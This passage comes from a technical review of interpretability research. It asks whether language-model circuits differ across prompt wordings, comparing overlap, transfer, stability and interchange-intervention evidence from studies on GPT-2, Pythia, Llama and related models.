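Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. To do this, it replaces one token's query, key or value vector with the one from a corrupted prompt, recalculates the head's output, and uses the gradient to estimate how much the result would change. Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on a task in which GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year. PEAP's circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than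 those of the usual method and were about as faithful.

To average these scores over many prompts, researchers need to know which positions in different prompts correspond. Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. In prompts about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, although one has more tokens. PEAP adds up the scores within each span and then averages the totals across prompts.

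The choice of spans affects the circuit. In the date task, a schema that treated the starting year as one span gave less faithful small circuits than one that separated its first two digits from its last two. Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas. When they told Claude which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human schemas. The models under study were GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, which are not reasoning models.

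The same labels could help align attribution graphs. In the invented example with ten nodes, suppose two of the eight shared features have moved to tokens with a different role. If researchers match nodes by both feature and role, the graphs share 6 nodes out of 10 + 11 − 6 = 15, an overlap of 0.40. Matching by exact position would give a false overlap of 0, and matching by feature alone would still count the two moved features as shared.

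Schemas handle insertions only partly. Every token must belong to a span, and every span must occur in all the prompts. An extra "banana" would therefore have to join a neighbouring span, which would mix its effects with those of the other tokens in that span. Reordering is a bigger problem because the spans must always come in the same order. A schema that labels the two names by role, as giver and recipient, cannot cover both name orders that Franco and colleagues used. A connection from the giver to the recipient is possible in one order, but causal masking rules it out in the other.

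### Added words in reasoning models

Of the models graphed in these experiments, only Qwen3-1.7B had reasoning training. *Mid-Think* (2026) counts Qwen3's thinking models among mainstream reasoning models. But Shimgekar and colleagues made Qwen3-1.7B answer in one token, so it wrote no chain of thought before the answer they traced. They also combined its node measurements with those of the other two models.

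They do report its accuracy separately, as 28.0% on the original questions, 28.3% with random words and 23.0% with polite ones. The random words that did so much harm to Gemma had almost no effect here. When transcoders replaced the model's MLPs, however, random words lowered accuracy from 29.3% to 23.7%. The transcoders introduced a sensitivity to random words that the original model did not have, which is a reason for caution about them.

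GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash were also trained to reason, but their weights are not public, so Shimgekar and colleagues could measure only their accuracy. GPT-5-nano solved about 95% of the GSM8K problems whichever kind of word they added. Such a high score suggests that it reasoned before giving its one-token answer. Gemini's accuracy on the same problems fell from 82% to 53% with random words, so reasoning training does not reliably protect a model from added words in this format.

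When a reasoning model does write a chain of thought, a word added at the end of the question still comes before all of it, so the word can affect activations throughout the chain of thought even if an experimenter keeps the written text the same. The word also comes before the formatting tokens at the start of the response, where Hu and colleagues found some of the features that contribute to "Wait". A change in those features could affect hesitation much later in the text. The effect might also be slight, because the model's attention would be divided among thousands of tokens.

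The kind of graph that Hu and colleagues drew for a reasoning model may also be more sensitive to wording because its edges pass through the base model's MLPs, whose response depends on the input. Rewording the question could therefore change the weight between two features even when both are at the same position and attention plays no part. An ordinary transcoder graph would keep that weight fixed.

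## The view that different wordings use different mechanisms

On one view, when researchers find different circuits for two wordings of a task, the model really does work differently on each wording, and the difference is not a fault in their method. Circuit research usually defines a task as a set of prompts that a person would solve in the same way, but training a model to predict text doesn't require the model to solve them all in one way.

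The best evidence for this view would be a circuit that works on one wording and fails on another. For example, a circuit found on one sentence pattern might reproduce 90% of the model's behaviour on new prompts with that pattern but only 30% on prompts with a second pattern, while a different circuit of the same size reproduces 90% on the second. Shifted token positions couldn't explain this result, because the test measures the model's output and doesn't compare node labels. The first circuit would have to lack something that the model uses on the second pattern.

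Researchers have some evidence of this kind, but much of the case for different mechanisms depends on how much the circuits overlap, which is easier to measure but harder to interpret. The main experiments all used models without reasoning training.

### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how circuits depend on the sentence template. Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. For example, after "The books on the table", the model should prefer plural verbs to singular ones. Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version in which the noun that controls the verb is switched from singular to plural or vice versa.

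Wu and colleagues used their own refinement of EAP-IG to score every connection separately for each of 1,000 prompts, rather than averaging scores over prompts. They ranked the connections by the size of their scores on each prompt, then drew a two-dimensional map that places prompts with similar rankings close together. They also built a circuit for each prompt from its highest-scoring connections and calculated the Jaccard overlap of every pair of circuits. They made the circuits large enough that their faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of a perfect score.

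In both comparisons, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Random error in the scores is unlikely to explain this split, since it should lower the overlap everywhere, not just between particular templates. Circuits were also usually similar when prompts used the same template with different words.

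Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. In one of these, the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits missed the faithfulness target even with 6,000 connections, about 20% of the model's total.

The split in GPT-2 small may come from where the noun that controls the next verb appears in each template. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so its number is available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun comes six words earlier, and attention heads have to carry its number forward. If so, the mechanisms differ because the templates pose different problems. This explanation is untested, since Wu and colleagues compared which connections mattered, not what information they carried.

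### Whether a task has a complete circuit

People can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because the next template might use connections that no earlier one did.

This conclusion goes further than their results. An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, and the agreement templates formed only two groups. If new templates kept falling into known groups, a finite sample could be enough. But researchers have no principled way to predict which templates will share a circuit, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

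Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small divide by name order, and they treat the circuit for a single prompt as a useful unit of study. Wu and colleagues see the same kind of division as a weakness of the model. A person can do the indirect-object task with one procedure, by finding all the names, removing the one that repeats and giving the one that is left. A model that uses one procedure for some templates and another for the rest has learned redundant algorithms. Wu and colleagues think such a model has compressed its training data less well than it could have, and is less intelligent for that reason.

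As an alternative, they suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would tie tasks to the model rather than to human judgement. But each task would then have one circuit by definition, and its boundaries would depend on how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same.

The practical concern is steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by intervening on a circuit. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit from one prompt favoured the wrong verb form on another. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The circuit from the prompt about senators gave the wrong form 0.22 more probability than the correct one. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13.

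In the other direction, the transfer mostly worked. The circuit from the prompt about teachers gave the correct form a lead of 0.26 on the prompt about senators, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This is only one pair of prompts, and they differ in whether the correct verb is singular or plural as well as in sentence pattern. Still, the example shows that an intervention can backfire on a prompt unlike those used to design it. Wu and colleagues suggest trusting an intervention more when the circuits for different templates are more alike.

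### Sparse training as a remedy

If redundant circuits are the problem, a model with fewer connections might have to reuse the same circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this on small code models that other researchers had trained with most weights forced to zero. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it had to predict what follows "else" and "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's connections.

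Sparse training did not make the circuits for different templates overlap more. The fairest comparison is between an ordinary model and a sparse model with similar prediction error. The sparse model had 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On the quotation task, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both.

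Among the sparse models, overlap increased as the number of nonzero weights fell. From the model with 14.8 million nonzero weights to the one with 0.9 million, it rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other task. However, overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by an amount similar to the increase on the quotation task. The sparser models may have had fewer parts available, so that unrelated computations shared more of them.

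These circuits also differed much less than those for subject-verb agreement. Two random sets of connections of this size would have an overlap of about 0.03, so circuits with an overlap of 0.3 or 0.4 have a lot in common. Wu and colleagues describe the circuits as different in both cases, although only the subject-verb agreement circuits share almost no connections.

### Moving a circuit to another version of the task

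Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits work on other versions of a task. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using circuits that contained 5% of each model's connections.

They first showed that a faithful circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, in which a model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must then say what one of the boxes contains. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 15% of its connections came only from the addition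 circuit, 55% came only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% were in both.

Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism. But mixing did not always produce a circuit that worked on both tasks. When Rai and colleagues used the simpler EAP method on the same mixture, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

They then made 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the wording or word order, some changed the kind of names, and others made the problem longer or more complicated. For each pair of variants that differed in one respect, the researchers found a circuit on each and tested it on the other:

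shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts would normally produce. They estimated this variation by repeatedly resampling the 200 test prompts for each variant, which typically gave a threshold of about 0.06.

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Fewer than a third of the pairs therefore had interchangeable circuits, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded. A transfer that works in only one direction could mean that one mechanism includes everything in the other, or that two distinct mechanisms share some parts.

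In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit from prompts that mention the right name second scored 0.55 on prompts that mention it first, about as well as those prompts' own circuit, which scored 0.59. The circuit from prompts that mention the right name first scored only 0.52 on prompts that mention it second, where their own circuit scored 0.85. The two groups of circuits that Franco and colleagues found therefore don't correspond to two circuits that each work only on their own prompts.

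Circuits also transferred in only one direction when Rai and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as "Mary was talking on the phone", to the indirect-object prompts. In Llama, the circuit from the longer prompts worked on the original ones, but the original circuit fell short on the longer prompts, scoring 0.83 against 0.98. In GPT-2 small, only the circuit from the original prompts transferred.

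The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. The table gives the faithfulness of each transferred circuit as a percentage, with the score of the tested variant's own circuit in brackets. In the entity-binding pairs, the variants differ in which item of an eight-item list the question is about.

| Model | Variant A | Variant B | Overlap | A's circuit tested on B | B's circuit tested on A |
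|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 0.30 | 56 (83) | 60 (73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | Letters | 0.38 | 78 (92) | 79 (90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names | Letters | 0.39 | 76 (84) | 66 (93) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three people | Added sentence | 0.47 | 91 (98) | 73 (98) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First item | Eighth item | 0.45 | 52 (91) | 79 (97) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third item | Eighth item | 0.46 | 39 (93) | 96 (108) |
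| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth item | Eighth item | 0.48 | 63 (93) | 92 (98) |

Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" caused failures in all three models, the most consistent result. Some of the other failures were mild. In three pairs, one of the transferred circuits still recovered more than 90% of the model's behaviour and counted as a failure only because the variant's own circuit did better. One of those circuits scored above 100% because it separated the right answer from the wrong ones more strongly than the full model did.

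Few of these pairs change only the phrasing. Most change the kind of name, the number of people or the position of the answer in a list. The closest test of plain rewording used three ways of asking Llama for a sum, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?". Every circuit transferred from one wording to another came within 0.03 of the faithfulness of the second wording's own circuit. The evidence for different mechanisms is therefore stronger when a change affects what the model has to keep track of than when it affects only the phrasing.

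The threshold for failure may also be too low. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but not the discovery prompts, which they used to find the circuits. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, so some of the smaller shortfalls might come from the choice of discovery prompts.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. To do this, they score every connection on each prompt and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's set into 20 numbers, group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and then find a separate circuit for each group.

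When given a mix of prompts from different tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants. Random groups of the same size produced a similar division in two of the seven. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

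The method's automatic rule typically produced ten groups when there were only two or three variants to separate, so Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by transfer.

The transfer test is necessary because prompts can form distinct clusters even when their circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet each circuit was as faithful on the other kind of sum as the circuit found for that kind. Wu and colleagues tested transfer on only one pair of prompts, so there is reason for caution about the clusters in their map.

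### Circuit stability and generalisation

If a model uses different mechanisms for prompts that should be equivalent, it might also make more mistakes on some of them. Sun tested this idea with a formal measure of circuit stability. The measure starts from a score for every connection e in the model, averaged over the prompts in one part of a task:

c(e) = average of (performance measure with e ablated − performance measure of the full model)

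Ablating a connection here means patching it. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit because it has no cutoff for which connections belong to the circuit.

To compare two parts of a task, Sun ranks the connections by their scores in each part and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. With n connections and no ties, if d is the difference between a connection's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

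For example, suppose four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on short sums and 2, 1, 3, 4 on long sums. The squared differences in rank, d², add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average correlation between two randomly drawn parts is greater than ε. More common parts are more likely to be drawn, so instability on rare prompts counts for less.

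This measure avoids the arbitrary choice of circuit size that affects Jaccard overlap, but it includes the order of tens of thousands of connections that hardly matter, and noise can easily change that order.

Sun applied the measure to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with a separate soft circuit for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. Linking combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second, and accuracy differed by more than 20% between some combinations and their reverses. If the model treated a + b and b + a as the same problem, reversing the numbers should change neither the circuit nor the accuracy.

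The number of families depends strongly on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one family, and most appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. These results can show that some combinations are more alike than others, but not how many separate mechanisms the model has.

Sun's experiment with phi-1.5, another small model, is closer to a test of rewording. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value can't change the correct answer, but phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the correct answer. The circuits differed there too, but accuracy was more stable. A change of circuit is therefore a warning sign only when the change to the prompt shouldn't affect the correct answer.

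These findings suggest that circuit instability may be informative, but they are correlations on a few tasks. Sun didn't make a circuit more stable and then check whether the model generalised better. An unfamiliar format could also change the circuit and reduce accuracy without either effect causing the other.

In a further experiment that has some bearing on reasoning models, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible, with and without examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting increased both accuracy and circuit stability. But Sun divided the questions at random, so the experiment measured how much the circuits varied between samples of questions, not between wordings.

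### What low overlap cannot show

How stable a model's circuit appears across prompts depends partly on which units researchers count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on each of six tasks with single-token answers, in five models. Whole attention heads and MLPs that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 89% of any one circuit. When the units were single neurons, the figure was 4%.

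The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between the circuits that two methods produced for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that EAP-IG produced for two different tasks. The low overlap between methods can't be due to a difference in mechanism, because the model and the prompts were the same.

Circuits with low overlap can also share an important part. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the circuits for paraphrases of one indirect-object prompt were limited to 500 connections each. The circuits differed, but 66 connections appeared in all of them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions for rating a text changed some of the connections in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but the overlap in components stayed above 45%. Neither result shows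 whether the changed connections were important.

Failed transfer is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap is, because it tests whether the differences between two circuits affect the output, and one missing connection can matter more than a hundred others. In Rai and colleagues' study, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an overlap of only 0.36, yet they were interchangeable. The entity-binding circuits for the fourth and eighth items had a higher overlap, 0.48, but neither worked in place of the other.

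Even a clear failure to transfer has more than one explanation. The circuit may omit a connection that ranked just below the cutoff, and a slightly larger circuit might transfer. The model might also run the same algorithm with different heads on different prompts, in which case each circuit would fail on the other's prompts. Sun accepts that circuit stability can't detect when different circuits implement the same algorithm, and considers duplicate mechanisms undesirable in any case. Researchers have to find out what the connections compute to tell whether two circuits implement different algorithms or the same one.

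## The view that different circuits carry out the same mechanism

A model may have several routes that carry the same information. If a circuit needs only one of them, a trivial difference between two sets of prompts can determine which one the discovery procedure keeps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads A and B each pass the right answer to the output, and that either is enough. ACDC deletes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than 0.001. On one set of prompts, deleting A's connection changes the output by 0.0004, so ACDC deletes it and then has to keep B's, the only route left. On another set, deleting A's connection changes the output by 0.0012, so ACDC keeps it and deletes B's instead. The two circuits share neither connection, although the model used both heads on both sets of prompts.

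*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this outcome "phantom specialization". The circuits appear to be specialised for different inputs, but tests of their function show no corresponding difference. If this is common, the low overlaps in the template experiments are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem.

### Copying common and rare words

To test the idea, the researchers needed to change a prompt without changing the task. They used a copying task in which each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. The words' meanings don't matter, so any word can replace any other.

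To vary how common the words were, the researchers sorted them by frequency in the Pythia models' training text and formed four bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, the researchers generated three separate sets of prompts and used ACDC to find a circuit for each set. Repeating this for five Pythia models, none of them trained to reason, gave 75 circuits.

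The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, so rare words were not much harder for them. Pythia-70M did so only 30% to 67% of the time, which makes its circuits less informative.

The circuits looked specialised in structure. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for the rarest band of words contained 3.2% of the model's connections, and those for the most common band contained 2.5%. The share of a circuit's connections that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. The connections alone might suggest that larger models develop separate mechanisms for rare words.

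The table compares the circuits' overlap with their accuracy. The last column gives the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remains when the circuit has only the connections found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition (%) | Accuracy on other conditions (%) | Kept by connections in all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 | 71 |
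| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 | 53 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 | 45 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 | 14 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from two sets of prompts in the same band. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency affects which connections ACDC selects, but the effect is small. The circuits also worked nearly as well on other conditions as on their own.

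The averages don't show one asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

### The shared core

In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Different mechanisms could produce this result, but so could redundancy within a shared mechanism. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, and ACDC keeps A's connection in three conditions and B's in the other two. Neither connection appears in all five, so the connections common to all five include no path through either head.

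The researchers therefore relaxed the rule and kept every connection found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so one set of connections was enough for both common and rare words.

The core also contains the expected parts. Language models usually copy in two steps. Previous-token heads record at each word which word came before it, and induction heads use these records to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In Pythia-1B, every head the researchers labelled as an induction head belonged to the strict core. By contrast, about nine in ten of the connections found in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three circuits, so most of them are chance results of the search.

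Another test is harder to interpret. The researchers added each condition's own connections to the strict core and found that accuracy on other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the condition itself. They describe the added connections as found in only one condition. In every model, however, the gain on the condition itself equals the entire accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore seem to include some that several conditions share, and those would be expected to help on other conditions.

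Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set deleted connections to zero instead of giving them values from corrupted prompts. They take this as a sign that the patching method caused the advantage, but zeroing also reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, where a small advantage would be hard to detect.

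The circuits that EAP-IG found had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's, but they too showed no consistent advantage on their own conditions. The largest difference was 4.6 points.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The way researchers test a circuit affects whether they notice missing connections. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components, and the circuit includes only one of these connections. In edge-level evaluation, that connection carries values from the original prompt, while the other 39 carry values from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, all 40 carry values from the original prompt because the head belongs to the circuit.

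In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scored 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation, a gap of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation, the more lenient test, would conclude that the strict core was an almost complete circuit and miss that most of its accuracy came from connections outside it.

In any comparison between wordings, two circuits with the same heads but different connections are identical under source-level evaluation, so a successful transfer shows only that the heads are the same.

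### Interchange interventions

Transfer tests do not show whether the activations inside the circuit mean the same thing on different prompts. An interchange intervention tests this by moving activations from one prompt to another. The researchers ran a model on a prompt of common words and a prompt of rare words, then, at a single layer, replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with that of the other. If the model uses the same internal format for common and rare words, it should produce the target word from the prompt that supplied the activations.

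In the four larger models, exchanges succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands at the best layer. Success rates for exchanges between bands and within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Exchanges never worked in the first three layers, so the result depends on the layer at which the researchers intervene.

The test is easier to pass than it appears from these figures. The best layer was the last one in three of the five models and the third from last in the other two. By then, the model has already found the target word, and its output depends almost entirely on the activations that the researchers replaced. Two quite different mechanisms would pass if both left the answer in the same form at the end. The result shows that the bands share an output format, but it is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

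The model does settle on its prediction later for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers read off its best guess after each layer, it reached its final prediction 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. They don't know what causes the delay, but the same components may need more layers to reach a rare word.

### A control with two real mechanisms

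Finding no difference would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

The researchers trained ten models, seven of which learned both rules. In six of these seven, switching off the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. So before looking for any circuits, the researchers had established that these six models had two mechanisms.

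The procedure from the main experiment detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 58%, where guessing between the two options would give 50%.

The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this clearly separated. The researchers acknowledge that two mechanisms that compete or share parts in an ordinary language model might be harder to detect.

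The researchers also repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, using a single sentence pattern and nouns of different frequencies. Circuits from different frequency bands again overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. In every model, connections found in at least three of five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, of 1.9 points. The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference in the copying task is not a general effect of word frequency. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

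All these tests could have missed two kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at every token position at once, so the circuits would still transfer perfectly if the model used a connection at one position for common words and at another for rare words. The experiments also treated heads and MLPs as whole units, so they could not show whether a connection carried different features in different bands. Franco and colleagues found differences of this second kind in GPT-2, where one head received partly opposite signals depending on the order of two names. Attribution graphs track both features and positions, so feature graphs might not match even though these circuits showed no specialisation.

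### A shared core in graphs for concepts

Feature graphs also provide some evidence for a shared core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* introduces concept-targeted attribution, which traces how a model came to represent a concept instead of how it chose its next token. The researchers build an attribution graph in the usual way, but replace the output token with the score of a linear probe. To make the probe for toxicity, they average the model's activations separately over toxic and harmless texts and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction θ, and the probe score of a new prompt with residual stream x is the dot product θ · x.

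Toxicity graphs and ordinary graphs identify different features on the same prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, which has no reasoning training, removing features found only in the toxicity graphs lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the ordinary graphs changed the next token every time but hardly affected the score. Two graphs of the same model and prompt can therefore differ because they have different targets.

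The researchers drew attribution graphs for 100 prompts for each of four concepts. The graphs differed mainly in peripheral features. The features that best predicted the probe score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, which the researchers interpret as a stable core. This ratio was highest for toxicity and sentiment and lower for reasoning. "Reasoning" here refers to questions that require combining two facts rather than recalling one, and the model did not write a chain of thought.

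A random feature is a weak baseline, because most features are inactive on most prompts. Selecting features for how well they predict also favours recurring ones, since a feature that appears once in 100 prompts can't predict much. Even so, several of the best predictors of truthfulness appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 graphs. For reasoning, the selected features explained at most 14% of the variation in the probe score, so they may not form much of a core.

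Features can also recur because the prompts share a subject. One feature appeared in 87 of the 100 sentiment graphs but was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably responds to the style of a review. Another feature appeared in 71 reasoning graphs and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may recur only because many of the multi-step questions asked for a comparison.

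### Instructions and examples

Replacing an instruction with examples changes a prompt far more than rewording the instruction does. "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" have the same answer but share almost no words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that serve the same function in both kinds of prompt. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training.

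They passed each head's output through the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores. For some heads, the highest-scoring tokens described the task, such as "cities" for prompts about capitals or "opposite" for prompts about antonyms. The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualified if, on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, its ten highest-scoring tokens included at least one from a list of words for the task.

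Averaged over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. That figure alone is modest evidence, because the criterion is loose and, as Li and Subramani found, whole heads tend to overlap more than smaller units.

The patching experiment is more convincing. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over instruction prompts, scaled them up, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". They did the same with averages from example prompts, and both raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The experiment transfers outputs between differently worded prompts before the model has retrieved the answer, so it tests an intermediate step that the exchanges in the Pythia models did not test.

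The shared heads are only part of the mechanism. They restored between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Earlier research had found another set of heads that represent the task, and these mostly differ between instructions and examples. For the same task, the model apparently has some parts that both prompt styles share and some that are specific to one style.

The shared heads also help explain why wording affects accuracy. On the antonym task, accuracy varied up to fourfold between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and did so more strongly. When Yang and colleagues amplified these heads on prompts that had failed, some answers became correct. Rewording a prompt can therefore lower accuracy by weakening a mechanism without replacing it, though the circuit might still appear to have changed after pruning.

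Some changes to the prompt do bring in a different mechanism. In one task, the model had to pick the even number from each pair. It was right 94% of the time when the examples were clear. When the even number also came first in every example, the model used another rule that fitted the examples. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and heads associated with "first" became more active.

Yang and colleagues also ran the patching experiment on a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But the tasks have very short answers, and the experiment measures the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism for different wordings once it has written a chain of thought.

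### Pooling features across phrasings

If different phrasings of a prompt share a core, combining their graphs should make that core easier to find. Friedman and Song include a tool for combining graphs with Circuit-Diff, their method for finding the features that change after an edit to one fact in the model. Circuit-Diff scores each feature in a graph based on how much the edit changed its activation and its influence on the answer.

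For each phrasing, the tool adds up a feature's scores over all token positions and divides the total by the median for that phrasing, so that no phrasing dominates. It discards features that became more active on some phrasings and less active on others. It then combines the remaining scores with a power mean:

pooled score = (average over phrasings of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines whether consistency or strength counts for more. Suppose one feature scores 4 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 16 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = 1/2, their pooled scores are 4 and 1, so the consistent feature ranks higher. With ρ = 2, the scores are 4 and 8, so the order reverses. Comparing the two rankings could help separate a shared core from features that matter for only one phrasing.

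Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it. In their other results, one feature ranked near the top for 12 of 25 facts, most of them unrelated, and had no recognisable meaning. They suspect it tracks the editing procedure itself. A feature that recurs across phrasings could likewise reflect an incidental similarity between them, such as punctuation. The rule about direction also assumes that a feature has the same role in every wording. If a feature supported the answer in one wording and opposed it in another, the tool would discard this evidence that the mechanisms differed.

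### Tests that separate the two views

The evidence for one mechanism and for several comes largely from different changes to the prompt. Varying word frequency changes which words appear but not their arrangement, while a new template changes the syntax and therefore the positions from which the model has to retrieve information. Both views can therefore be right about the prompts they are based on.

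The contrast is most direct in subject-verb agreement. When Wu and colleagues changed the sentence template in GPT-2 small, circuits from the two groups of templates shared almost no connections. In the Pythia models, where only the nouns changed and the template stayed fixed, circuits from different bands had average overlaps of 0.54 to 0.84. The comparison is rough because the models and discovery methods differ.

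Adding or removing words falls between these cases. In a side experiment, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removed the ten filler words from the copying task and found new circuits in Pythia-160M. The new circuits had an overlap of 0.54 with the original ones. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit on both kinds of prompt.

| Circuit found on | Tested on short prompts (%) | Tested on long prompts (%) |
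|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, without filler | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Long prompts, with filler | 88.9 | 92.4 |

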